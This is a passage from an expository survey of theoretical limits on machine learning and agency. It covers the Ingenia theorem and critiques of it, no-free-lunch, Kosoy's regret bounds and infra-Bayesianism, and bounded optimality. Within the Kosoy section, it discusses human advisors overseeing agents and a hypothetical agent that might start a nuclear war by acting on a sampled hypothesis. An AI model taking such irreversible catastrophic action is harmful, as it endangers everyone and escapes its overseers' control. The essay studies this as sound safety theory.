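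If the cipher is secure, no fast learner can predict the bit even slightly better than a coin toss. In modern cryptography, a cipher is secure if no fast algorithm can distinguish its output from random bits, and a learner that predicted the bit could be used to do that. So if secure ciphers exist, some rules are quick to compute but impossible to learn quickly, even with accuracy only slightly above chance. Valiant had already pointed this out in 1984. Assuming that secure ciphers exist is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because a problem can be hard in the worst case without providing the reliably hard instances that a cipher needs.

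### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human behaviour, like a cipher, is hard to learn from examples. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a person, and ask whether an engineer could find such a program by machine learning.

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people show in them. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant detail. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that does what she wants is certain to exist. Her candidate programs may all be fast to run, so any difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

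The paper calls her problem AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all behaviours under consideration, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Given a limit K on the length of the program, she must find an algorithm A such that, for a random situation,

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. Her method needs to succeed only with some probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be tiny, but they must be *non-negligible*, meaning they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

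Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, and people show three of them in any given situation. Picking at random gives a human-like behaviour 37.5 per cent of the time. If n is 1,000 and ε(n) is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia has to reach 37.5001 per cent. The result challenges the reply from approximation because the theorem rules out even this small improvement on chance. A program that is 40 per cent human-like, let alone 90 per cent, would have to improve on chance by far more.

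### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues reduce a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to Dr. Ingenia's. The input is a source of random examples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k. One of two things is certain to be true. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts y from x without error, or no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, predicts it with a probability above

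1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)),

where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, this allows an advantage over a coin toss of about 3 in 10 billion. The task is to decide which case holds. The two could hardly be further apart, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that no fast algorithm can tell them apart, on standard assumptions.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We can use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating x as the situation, y as the behaviour and k as the limit on length. Any one run may fail, so we run the method many times and count each resulting program's correct predictions on fresh examples. By Hoeffding's bound, about 7 million examples are enough to confirm an advantage of 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, and the number grows only polynomially as the advantage shrinks.

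If a perfect program exists, at least one run will very probably produce a program that does noticeably better than chance. If no program of at most k bits can beat chance, no run will. So we can tell from the best result which case we are in. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

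They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that claims that human-level AI is inevitable are false. They also argue that building the mind one capacity at a time cannot work, because if engineers could quickly build and join the parts, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

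Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that a fast method for predicting yes-or-no labels slightly better than chance on *every* distribution can be turned into a fast method that is almost always right. The new method runs the original repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and then takes a vote among all the hypotheses. The resulting program is longer, but otherwise a slight advantage on every distribution is as hard to achieve as near-perfection on every distribution. A slight advantage on one particular distribution, such as that of human behaviour, is far easier to achieve.

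The proof also depends on the limit on program length. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of at most k bits beats chance, but a program of k + 1 bits might still be perfect. A method free to output programs of 2k bits could therefore succeed in both cases, so it would not tell them apart and the proof would not apply to it. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to buy more memory by replacing K with a larger limit, but the larger limit makes the task easier for any given source of behaviour.

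### Whether human behaviour is an arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia's task is described with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution that an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a fast program can generate samples from it. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on those other distributions. It then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

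Guerzhoy concludes that van Rooij and colleagues have proved that some easily computed functions are not learnable, which is true but already well known. To reach their conclusion about human minds, they would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. They assume that their idealisations make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring her method to cope with arbitrary distributions may make it much harder. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

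Guerzhoy also applies the proof to tasks that machines plainly can learn. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and since 2012 neural networks have learned to label such pictures well. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step of the proof still applies, and it seems to show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. The same substitution works for deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this task from a handful of examples, so an argument that would rule it out must be missing something.

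The proof leaves out the structure of the particular task. Photographs are not random arrays of pixels, and a person playing chess nearly always makes a legal move. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical puzzle intractable because the general problem, 3-SAT, is NP-hard. A puzzle is easy to solve if each of its conditions involves only two true-or-false variables.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human beings, and the theorem's low bar for success makes the proof harder to repair. Suppose behaviours are text messages of up to 100 characters. Almost no random string is something a person would send, so the chance level is close to zero. A program that always replies "OK" would be human-like in perhaps one situation in a hundred. That beats chance by a wide margin, so the program solves AI-by-Learning for the distribution of human text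 messages. The theorem's conclusion would hold for real people only if their behaviour looked random to every fast learner, as encrypted text does.

Guerzhoy sees two difficulties with the objection that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers. First, people have little working memory and usually follow a complicated procedure with pen and paper. Learning the procedure may become easy if the examples include what they write down along the way, and may be impossible for an uninteresting reason if the examples leave it out. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, but that is no obstacle to learning how people talk, plan or play chess. Second, the algorithms that people carry out may be ones for which someone has already written a program, and the learner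 could find that program in its data.

Guerzhoy accepts that learning human behaviour might be intractable and that a proof might be possible. Such a proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to account for *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The convolutional networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, a bias that suits photographs. Guerzhoy also accepts that nobody may ever find an equally good bias for human behaviour as a whole.

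The dispute resembles others about what AI can do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* classifies several prominent critics' arguments and finds that even the ones that can be stated formally are far from proofs. The usual reasons are that the relevant cognitive science is too undeveloped and that worst-case results do not cover the average case.

### How van Rooij and colleagues answer the evidence from working systems

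In their 2024 article, van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI systems already behave in impressively human ways. They reply that this is to be expected in casual tests. They argue that because engineers use fast methods, or cut slow ones short, their systems must fail at the intractable task and be wrong in exponentially many situations. Rigorous tests reveal these errors, so on this view anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough.

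However, errors under hard testing are equally likely if Guerzhoy is right and human behaviour is learnable but not yet fully learned. A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be wrong only rarely. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a program that errs on one in a million of them errs on more than 10²⁹⁴.

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it important that a fast program must be able to generate the distribution, because this means the distribution isn't completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes very little. A fast program can also generate ungrammatical strings that no person would ever utter, or the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

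*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) warns that AI researchers have a history of mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds, and that psychology's weak theoretical foundations leave it vulnerable to the same error. Van Rooij and Guest would prefer the two fields to work together on the scope and limits of computational models. These arguments do not depend on the Ingenia theorem, because a program that imitated people perfectly might still leave us unable to explain how people think.

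Imitating people is also a different task from choosing effectively. A navigation program that finds better routes than any taxi driver fails Dr. Ingenia's test whenever no driver would have taken those routes. Even a correct proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people would not establish how well machines can learn to choose.

### No free lunch

An older theorem underlies the dispute over arbitrary distributions, and people often cite it against any general theory of learning. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no learning method is better than any other if one averages over all possible rules with equal weight and counts only inputs the learner has not seen. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this "no free lunch" theorem as a formal version of the philosophical puzzle about induction that any finite experience is consistent with many different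 continuations.

A small example shows why this is true. Three switches have eight settings, and an unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each. Suppose a learner has seen the answers for six settings, all "yes". Four rules agree with this, because the last two answers can be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely, guessing "yes" both times gets one answer right on average, and so does guessing "no" both times, so the six observations don't help the learner predict the other two answers.

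The theorem applies to every learner, however fast its computer, so it has nothing to do with intractability. It depends entirely on giving all rules equal weight. With 20 switches there are 2^1,048,576 rules, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them have a program of at most 1,000 bits. Practically all of the weight therefore goes to rules that amount to a list of a million coin tosses. Someone who assumed the world was like this could not use past observations to predict new cases, including whether the sun will rise.

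The theorem does not rule out PAC learning, because PAC learning starts with a restricted list of hypotheses. If we put all 2^1,048,576 rules on the list, then by the formula for m we would need about 14.5 million examples to reach an error of 5 per cent, although there are only about a million different inputs. With the 3.5 billion mushroom rules, we would need 532. The restriction is an inductive bias, and so is the greater weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to short programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that free lunches exist once the problems have more structure.

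*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence. It proves that if we score an agent by its expected performance and let an opponent choose how often each task comes up, the score falls to the agent's performance on its worst task. An agent that scores 0.99 on each of 999 tasks and 0 on one more gets 0. Any claim of general intelligence based on expected performance must therefore state which distributions of tasks it covers. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory of intelligence and no reason to think one is impossible.

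However, a good inductive bias does not remove the computational problem. The learner facing the cipher has an ideal bias, since it is given the machine's design and lacks only the key, but it still cannot learn the rule in feasible time. A real learner can be guaranteed to succeed only if it has both a list of hypotheses that suits the world and a fast way to search that list.

### A learning problem that the axioms do not decide

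Shai Ben-David and colleagues found in 2019 that, for one learning problem, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a learner can succeed. In this problem, a website wants to choose a group of users that will include nearly as many of its future visitors as possible, knowing only a random sample of past visitors. In the mathematical version, users are points on a line, the website may choose any finite set of points, and an unknown finite set contains all the visitors. Whether any learner can do this depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the counting numbers and the points on a line, and Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown that the standard axioms leave this open. The result should not worry anyone who wants a theory of actual agents, because the "learner" here can be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could run, and the problem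 needs as many possible users as there are points on a line. If a computer stores each user as a 64-bit number, there are finitely many possible users, and the website can choose all of them.

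## Acting in an unknown world: regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

A program that labels photographs of mushrooms can continue after a mistake, but an agent that eats the wrong mushroom may die. An agent's choices also affect which examples it sees, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution of examples doesn't apply. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, set out in 2018 and restated in 2023, is the most explicit attempt to find guarantees for agents that act.

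Kosoy first specifies the guarantee an intelligent agent should satisfy, then looks for an algorithm that satisfies it. Kosoy plans to work out what any agent could achieve with unlimited computing power, then how much of that a real computer can achieve. A particular algorithm matters mainly as proof that a guarantee is attainable, and Kosoy is willing to discard it later.

### Regret as a definition of intelligence

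*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. For a policy π in an environment μ over T steps,

Regret(π, μ, T) = max E[total reward of π′ in μ] − E[total reward of π in μ],

where the maximum is over all policies π′, including the ones that someone who knew μ would choose.

Suppose a slot machine has two levers. One pays £1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It pulls each lever 100 times and then sticks with the one that paid more. The 100 pulls of the worse lever cost it £20 on average. It ends up with the worse lever about once in 500 games, so its expected regret over 10,000 pulls is about £24. Someone who knew which lever was better would expect to win £6,000.

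If the game goes on long enough, this agent's expected regret still grows in proportion to T, because it never corrects an unlucky choice. An agent that keeps testing both levers, but less and less often, can limit its regret to a multiple of log T.

A regret bound for a class of environments guarantees that regret is at most some function of the number of steps, T, in every environment in the class. The bound is useful if the function grows more slowly than T. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound is √T, regret is at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and at most 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step.

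Kosoy hopes to define intelligence by such a bound. It fits the informal definition well, because the agent starts without knowing its environment, yet in the long run serves its goals almost as well as if it had known. The bound also puts no conditions on how the agent works inside. It has to hold in every environment in the class, whereas AIXI is optimal only on average over its prior. Kosoy thinks this difference matters because, under a definition based on averages, it would be a coincidence that an intelligent agent does well in our world.

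Kosoy has also made a weaker claim about *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over environments, weighted by a prior. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must have a Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. On this view, the claim also holds for deep learning systems that learn from rewards, but nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks.

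### Two buttons

Kosoy illustrated the main obstacle with an agent facing two buttons. One sends the agent to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent can't find out which is which without pressing one. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to Hell anyway.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever in Heaven, and 0 in Hell. In world X, button A leads to Heaven and button B to Hell, while in world Y the buttons are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected regret after T steps is (1 − p)T in world X and pT in world Y. These add up to T, so whatever p is, the regret in at least one of the worlds is T/2 or more and grows in proportion to time.

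Both worlds are easy to program, so the class of all computable environments contains both. No agent therefore has a useful regret bound for that class, even with unlimited computing power. Regret compares the agent with a policy that pressed the other button, so an agent in Hell isn't optimal by this measure, though it would be asymptotically optimal.

Roughly, Kosoy calls an action a trap if it gives up a substantial part of the long-term reward still available. An unavoidable ending, such as the heat death of the universe, does not make an action a trap, because every action leads to it.

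The amount of regret depends on how one describes the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads to Heaven, so that there is one environment instead of two. The agent gets T/2 on average whichever button it presses, and no policy can do better, so its regret is zero. Yet its prospects are the same as if it had thought worlds X and Y equally likely. Kosoy acknowledges this. It is awkward for a definition of intelligence, which would need a rule for separating what the agent could have known from what was a matter of chance.

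This distinction matters even in worlds without traps. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only after the agent types a 20-bit password, and resets after every wrong attempt, so no mistake is permanent. Specifying the password adds only 20 bits to the description of the world, but the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. With a 100-bit password it would need about 6 × 10²⁹. Regret therefore can't be bounded by a fixed power of the description's length. Kosoy suggests that a better bound would count only the structured part of the description, which here is the terminal's rules, and treat the password as random.

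### Ways around traps

One could assume that the world contains few traps. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that this is the main reason humanity has survived. A single person or small group can rarely ruin everyone, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then resemble a long series of separate attempts, one per lifetime, in which later people learn from earlier failures.

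One participant in the discussion that followed objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. People know that nuclear war is a bad idea without having tried it. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because of scientific knowledge that no one could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that "learning" here means any way of coping with an initially unknown world, including thinking, and that governments acted on the ozone layer only after some damage was apparent.

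Kosoy then refined the assumption, suggesting that the world may come in layers, and that exploring each layer teaches enough to explore the next one safely. Evolution, human culture and individual people would be successive explorers. The world may be like this partly because much damage stays local and the sun supplies energy for repairs. But Kosoy conceded that it isn't clear whether the assumption amounts to more than the claim that the world is learnable, which is what needed explaining.

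Another possibility is to give the agent an advisor who knows where the traps are. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand control to a human advisor and learn from the advisor's actions which ones are safe. If the advisor knows which button leads to Heaven, the advisor presses it, and the agent avoids the trap without guessing. A regret bound is possible if the advisor avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability.

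The AI researcher Jessica Taylor asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. An advisor would need to understand much of what the agent knows to judge which of its plans are catastrophic. If the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor's next action may well be a disaster. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. Because the agent learns to act as the advisor would, it would then keep a diary too, and it wouldn't build a reactor without first writing an explanation the advisor could follow. Taylor replied that this essentially amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning process itself.

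A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* had a similar worry about a later scheme, which works only if people can accurately judge their own chances of success. It is also unclear how the advisor came to know about the traps. Children learn about dangers from their parents, and people inherit some caution from evolution, but, as Kosoy admits, this knowledge must have an original source.

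In the 2018 discussion, a critic recommended giving up regret bounds and maximising expected reward under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. If the prior gives world X a probability of 0.9, the agent presses A and expects 0.9T. If the world is actually Y, the agent ends up in Hell, but no agent with the same information had a better option. It would be strange to call the agent unintelligent because it was unlucky. The critic added that if such an agent suits our world, this is no coincidence, since evolution has tried out many priors.

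Kosoy resisted this for two reasons. First, an agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, it may never try a harmless action, such as raising its left arm, because it expects that doing so would send it to Hell. Second, even approximately maximising expected reward seems to be computationally feasible only for some classes of environments, and the known examples have no traps.

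### The cost of planning

Planning is easy if an agent knows its environment, can see what state it is in, and has few states to consider. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states and actions, with a reward and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. With 10 states, 2 actions and 50 steps to go, a program can work backwards from the last step and fill in a table of 1,000 entries. The agent can then look up the best action at each step.

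Planning is much harder if part of the state is hidden. Leike and Hutter report that deciding whether some policy has an expected reward above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete in this case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most specialists expect it to be larger. The problem is just as hard if the agent's actions only reveal the hidden part and never change it. Without a limit on the number of steps, the planning problem can even be undecidable.

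An agent that doesn't know which of several MDPs it is in has a hidden state of this sort, since its actions can reveal the true MDP but not change it. Kosoy notes that if traps are possible, finding the policy with the highest expected reward is intractable even for a small number of hypotheses, each with few states and no randomness. The agent learns by ruling out hypotheses, so with 100 of them there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of remaining hypotheses. An exact planner may have to consider a large fraction of these sets, because an action's value depends partly on what it would reveal.

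Kosoy has proposed looking for approximation algorithms for this problem, with guarantees like those for maximum cut. One proposal is to choose a simple baseline policy π₀ and measure a policy π by

(V(π) − V(π₀)) / (V(π*) − V(π₀)),

where V is expected reward under the prior and π* is the best policy. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves this ratio unchanged, unlike an ordinary approximation ratio. In 2023 the best achievable value of such a ratio was still an open question.

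A different approximation, *posterior sampling*, already has a guarantee if there are no traps. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and works out the best policy as if that hypothesis were true. It follows this policy for a while, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and draws again. It plans for one environment at a time, so it never has to consider all 10³⁰ sets of survivors.

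Suppose a slot-machine player knows that one lever pays with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, but not which is which, and at first gives each arrangement a probability of one half. Each pull multiplies the odds in favour of the true arrangement by 1.5 with probability 0.6, and divides them by 1.5 otherwise. After 100 pulls the odds are typically about 3,300 to 1. The player picks the wrong lever only when it draws the wrong arrangement from its current probabilities, so its mistakes become rare. Over an endless game it makes about 17 wrong pulls on average and loses an average of £3.44 in total.

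In the two-button problem, posterior sampling chooses a button at random and cannot undo the result. The critic who preferred a fixed prior gave a more worrying example. Suppose an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies. Each time the agent draws a hypothesis to act on, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. If no relevant evidence arrives, the chance of war passes one half by the fourteenth draw. An agent that maximised expected reward would compare the stakes and very probably never start one. Kosoy expected that a better algorithm would discard the pro-war hypothesis before acting on it, but had only a sketch of how this might work.

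### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy distinguishes two levels of computational feasibility. An algorithm is *weakly feasible* if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses. The number of hypotheses doubles with every extra bit of description, so a weakly feasible algorithm can take time exponential in the description length. An algorithm is *strongly feasible* if its running time is polynomial in the description length.

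There are about a million hypotheses of 20 bits, and a computer that tests a million per second can get through them in about a second. There are about 10³⁰¹ hypotheses of 1,000 bits, and testing them all would take more than 10²⁸⁴ years even at a billion per second. A strongly feasible algorithm whose running time was the cube of the description length would need a billion steps for 1,000 bits, which would take one second at a billion steps per second.

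Posterior sampling over an explicit list of hypotheses is weakly feasible if planning for each one is easy. In 2018, the only strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees that Kosoy knew of were for narrow settings, such as an MDP with few states. Requiring few states is a severe restriction, because a world of 100 objects that can each be in any of 10 conditions has 10¹⁰⁰ states.

Kosoy therefore looks for weakly feasible algorithms first and leaves strong feasibility until last. In the meantime, a design should at least be feasible if one allows for "miracles" like deep learning. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but people routinely train very large networks, and nobody can fully explain why the hard cases don't prevent this.

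A theory that relies on miracles has yet to complete the third step of the reply from approximation, which requires fast algorithms with guarantees. Its definitions and limits may still be correct, but it doesn't yet explain how an agent with limited computing power could meet them.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) constructed an algorithm that predicts any sequence a randomised program can generate in t steps, and it runs in time polynomial in t. They assumed that a fast algorithm can, in the average case, find the length of the shortest program that generates a given string within a time limit. This assumption is false if secure ciphers exist, because a cipher's output is one of the sequences their algorithm could then predict. In that case, a strongly feasible theory would have to leave out some of the sequences that fast programs can produce.

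### A world more complex than the agent

An agent can only use hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself, but the world contains the agent and much else. The true environment is therefore almost never among its hypotheses. In the abstract for a November 2025 talk, part of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, Kosoy described this as an inherent consequence of the world's complexity. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

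Kosoy's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, developed with Alex Appel. Each hypothesis is now a set Φ of environments instead of a single one. The set is convex, which means that if it contains two environments it also contains every random mixture of them. The value of a policy is what it achieves in the worst of them:

V(π, Φ) = min E[total reward of π in μ], over all μ in Φ.

Suppose a light is either on or off at each step, and the agent may bet £1 at even odds on which it will be, or pass. At odd-numbered steps the light follows a simple rule. At even-numbered steps another agent with a bigger computer controls it. A single hypothesis can describe the rule for the odd steps and allow anything at the even ones. The best policy for this hypothesis is to bet on the odd steps and pass on the even ones, which wins £500 in 1,000 steps whatever the other agent does. An agent that bet at every step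 could lose that £500 at the even steps if the other agent were able to simulate it.

Similarly, a small model can give a true description of a large world. For example, an agent can divide the possible positions of a robot's arm into 1,000 cells and assume the worst-case position within each cell. It then needs a plan for only 1,000 cells, and the plan's guarantee covers every position.

Regret now compares the agent's guaranteed reward with the best guarantee that any policy could have, given the true hypothesis. In the two-button problem, suppose a single hypothesis contains both world X and world Y. If the agent presses A, its worst case is 0. If it chooses by a fair coin toss that is independent of which world it is in, it gets T/2 on average in both worlds. No policy guarantees more, so its regret is zero. The trap is as dangerous as before, but regret no longer compares the agent with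 a policy chosen with knowledge of the right button.

Kosoy analysed regret for a version of this theory in a master's thesis on linear bandits, a kind of slot-machine problem in which each option's average payoff is a weighted sum of its known features. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026) applies a similar idea to prediction. A forecaster may name several outcomes at once, such as "rain or snow", and the true hypothesis may also allow several. The forecast is correct if one of the named outcomes happens and all of them are allowed by the true hypothesis. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee in N rounds must either stay below a fixed limit, grow like √N, or grow like N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

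The economist John Harsanyi published a well-known criticism of worst-case choice in 1975. Suppose someone in New York is offered a dull job there and a far better one in Chicago, which requires a flight. The worst possible result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person who judges options by their worst results takes the dull job.

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't always give this advice, because it takes the worst case over environments but averages over chance within each one. If the probability of a crash is about one in ten million in every environment in the set, the agent flies. But if the set includes an environment where the plane is certain to crash, the agent stays in New York, however far-fetched that environment is.

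Kosoy's more general version reduces this problem by giving each environment μ a degree of membership φ(μ) between 0 and 1. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the lowest value of

E[total reward of π in μ] + 1 − φ(μ).

Suppose the Chicago job is worth 0.9, the New York job is worth 0.4, and the environment where the plane is certain to crash has a membership of 0.05. Flying scores 0 + 0.95 = 0.95 in that environment and 0.9 in an ordinary one with full membership. The lower score, 0.9, is above 0.4, so the agent flies. If the crash environment had a membership of 0.7, flying would score 0.3 there and the agent would stay. Using degrees of membership meets Harsanyi's objection only if someone can choose them sensibly, which is as hard as choosing a good prior.

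### Fast prediction of structured sequences

In a post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy wrote that the most serious criticism of the programme was the gap between its theory and practical algorithms. Until then, the programme's models had been either toys, such as slot machines and small MDPs, or computationally infeasible. Kosoy presented a first answer in a November 2025 talk in Sydney on "ambiline program induction" and published it in three papers during 2026.

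The papers seek a predictor that is fast, has a proven limit on its mistakes and becomes almost perfect on a rich class of non-random sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) explains that earlier methods usually meet only two of these requirements. Solomonoff's method fails the first. Deep learning is fast and very successful but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes. Context-tree methods are fast and have proven limits, but often the only non-random sequences they learn are those that keep repeating the same block.

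*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures the complexity of a sequence by its smallest *straight-line program*, a list of rules that each build a longer string by joining shorter ones. For example, starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating block, but each doubling needs only two rules, one for the string and one for its swapped copy, so about 40 rules produce more than a million symbols.

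If the smallest program has size m, Kosoy's algorithm makes at most about m · log₂ n mistakes on the first n symbols, up to a constant factor. In the example, that is roughly 40 × 20 = 800 mistakes in a million predictions. The algorithm uses LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Its memory also grows only with m · log n, so on a sequence this regular it runs in time nearly proportional to the sequence's length. The algorithm is therefore strongly feasible and has a guarantee, for hypotheses much richer than a small MDP.

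*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extends the method to a broader measure that also captures patterns among evenly spaced symbols, such as every third one. The predictor for this measure still runs in polynomial time, but Kosoy had no useful bound on how much memory it needs. The third paper describes a predictor that needs very little memory and time on highly structured sequences, but its measure describes fewer patterns compactly. Whether every gain in efficiency requires some loss of expressiveness is an open question.

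All of these results are about deterministic sequences that the predictor observes but can't influence. Kosoy sees no barrier in principle to extending them and reports concrete leads for random processes and for agents that act to earn rewards. But an agent that acts can still fall into traps, where a mistake is irreversible, and faster prediction doesn't determine which action it should take.

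## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Most of the guarantees so far compare an agent with a standard that ignores how much computation the agent needs. The maximum cut of a graph, the exact Bayesian probability and the policy of an agent that already knew the environment are the same whatever machine the agent runs on. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed changing the standard instead of approximating it. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment. An agent can meet this standard exactly, though someone must first find the right program.

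### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian rejected three other definitions before arriving at their own. Under the first, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real agent can do this except in very simple environments, because working out the action takes time. Under the second, a "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose the game on time.

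The third definition, metalevel rationality, requires the agent to choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But this choice also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem. A chess player with time to examine 20 of 1,000 possible continuations has about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick the 20, too many to compare before moving.

Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing whole programs. Whatever a program does to decide what to think about is part of the program, and its running time counts. The bounded-optimal program for a machine M in an environment E is

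l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected reward when M runs l in E. A program that thinks past a deadline gets whatever reward the environment gives for doing nothing.

If the machine is finite, a best program must exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2²⁶ bits, about 67 million, so it can hold only finitely many programs. At least one of those programs has the highest expected score in a chess tournament against a given set of opponents, so this standard is attainable even if playing perfect chess is intractable.

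### A machine with three rules

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds, and its action has an expected reward of 0.2. Rule 2 takes 5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. A program runs some of the rules in order, and when the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action chosen by the best rule that has finished. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

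If the program runs all three rules in order, rule 1 finishes after 2 seconds, rule 2 after 7, and rule 3 after 14, which is too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the program's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only rule 3, which gives the best answers, is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running only rule 2 is also worth 0.25, and no other sequence does better, so a bounded-optimal agent earns 0.25.

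They also simulated a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Running a quick network first means that an answer is ready if the next letter comes early.

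For n rules with a total running time of L, a program can find the best sequence in about n² · L steps by filling in a table, much as in the knapsack problem. The table becomes too long only if the running times have many digits, and then rounding them quickly gives a nearly optimal sequence. The designer can also learn the rules. Suppose each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the designer estimates its reward to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian proved that, with high probability, the agent then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one.

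### A program for every deadline

A small change to the machine can change which program is best. On a machine twice as fast, rule 3 takes 3.5 seconds, and running it alone is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Running rule 2 alone is worth only 0.375, although it was one of the best programs on the slower machine.

Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property that tolerates such differences. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that

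V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

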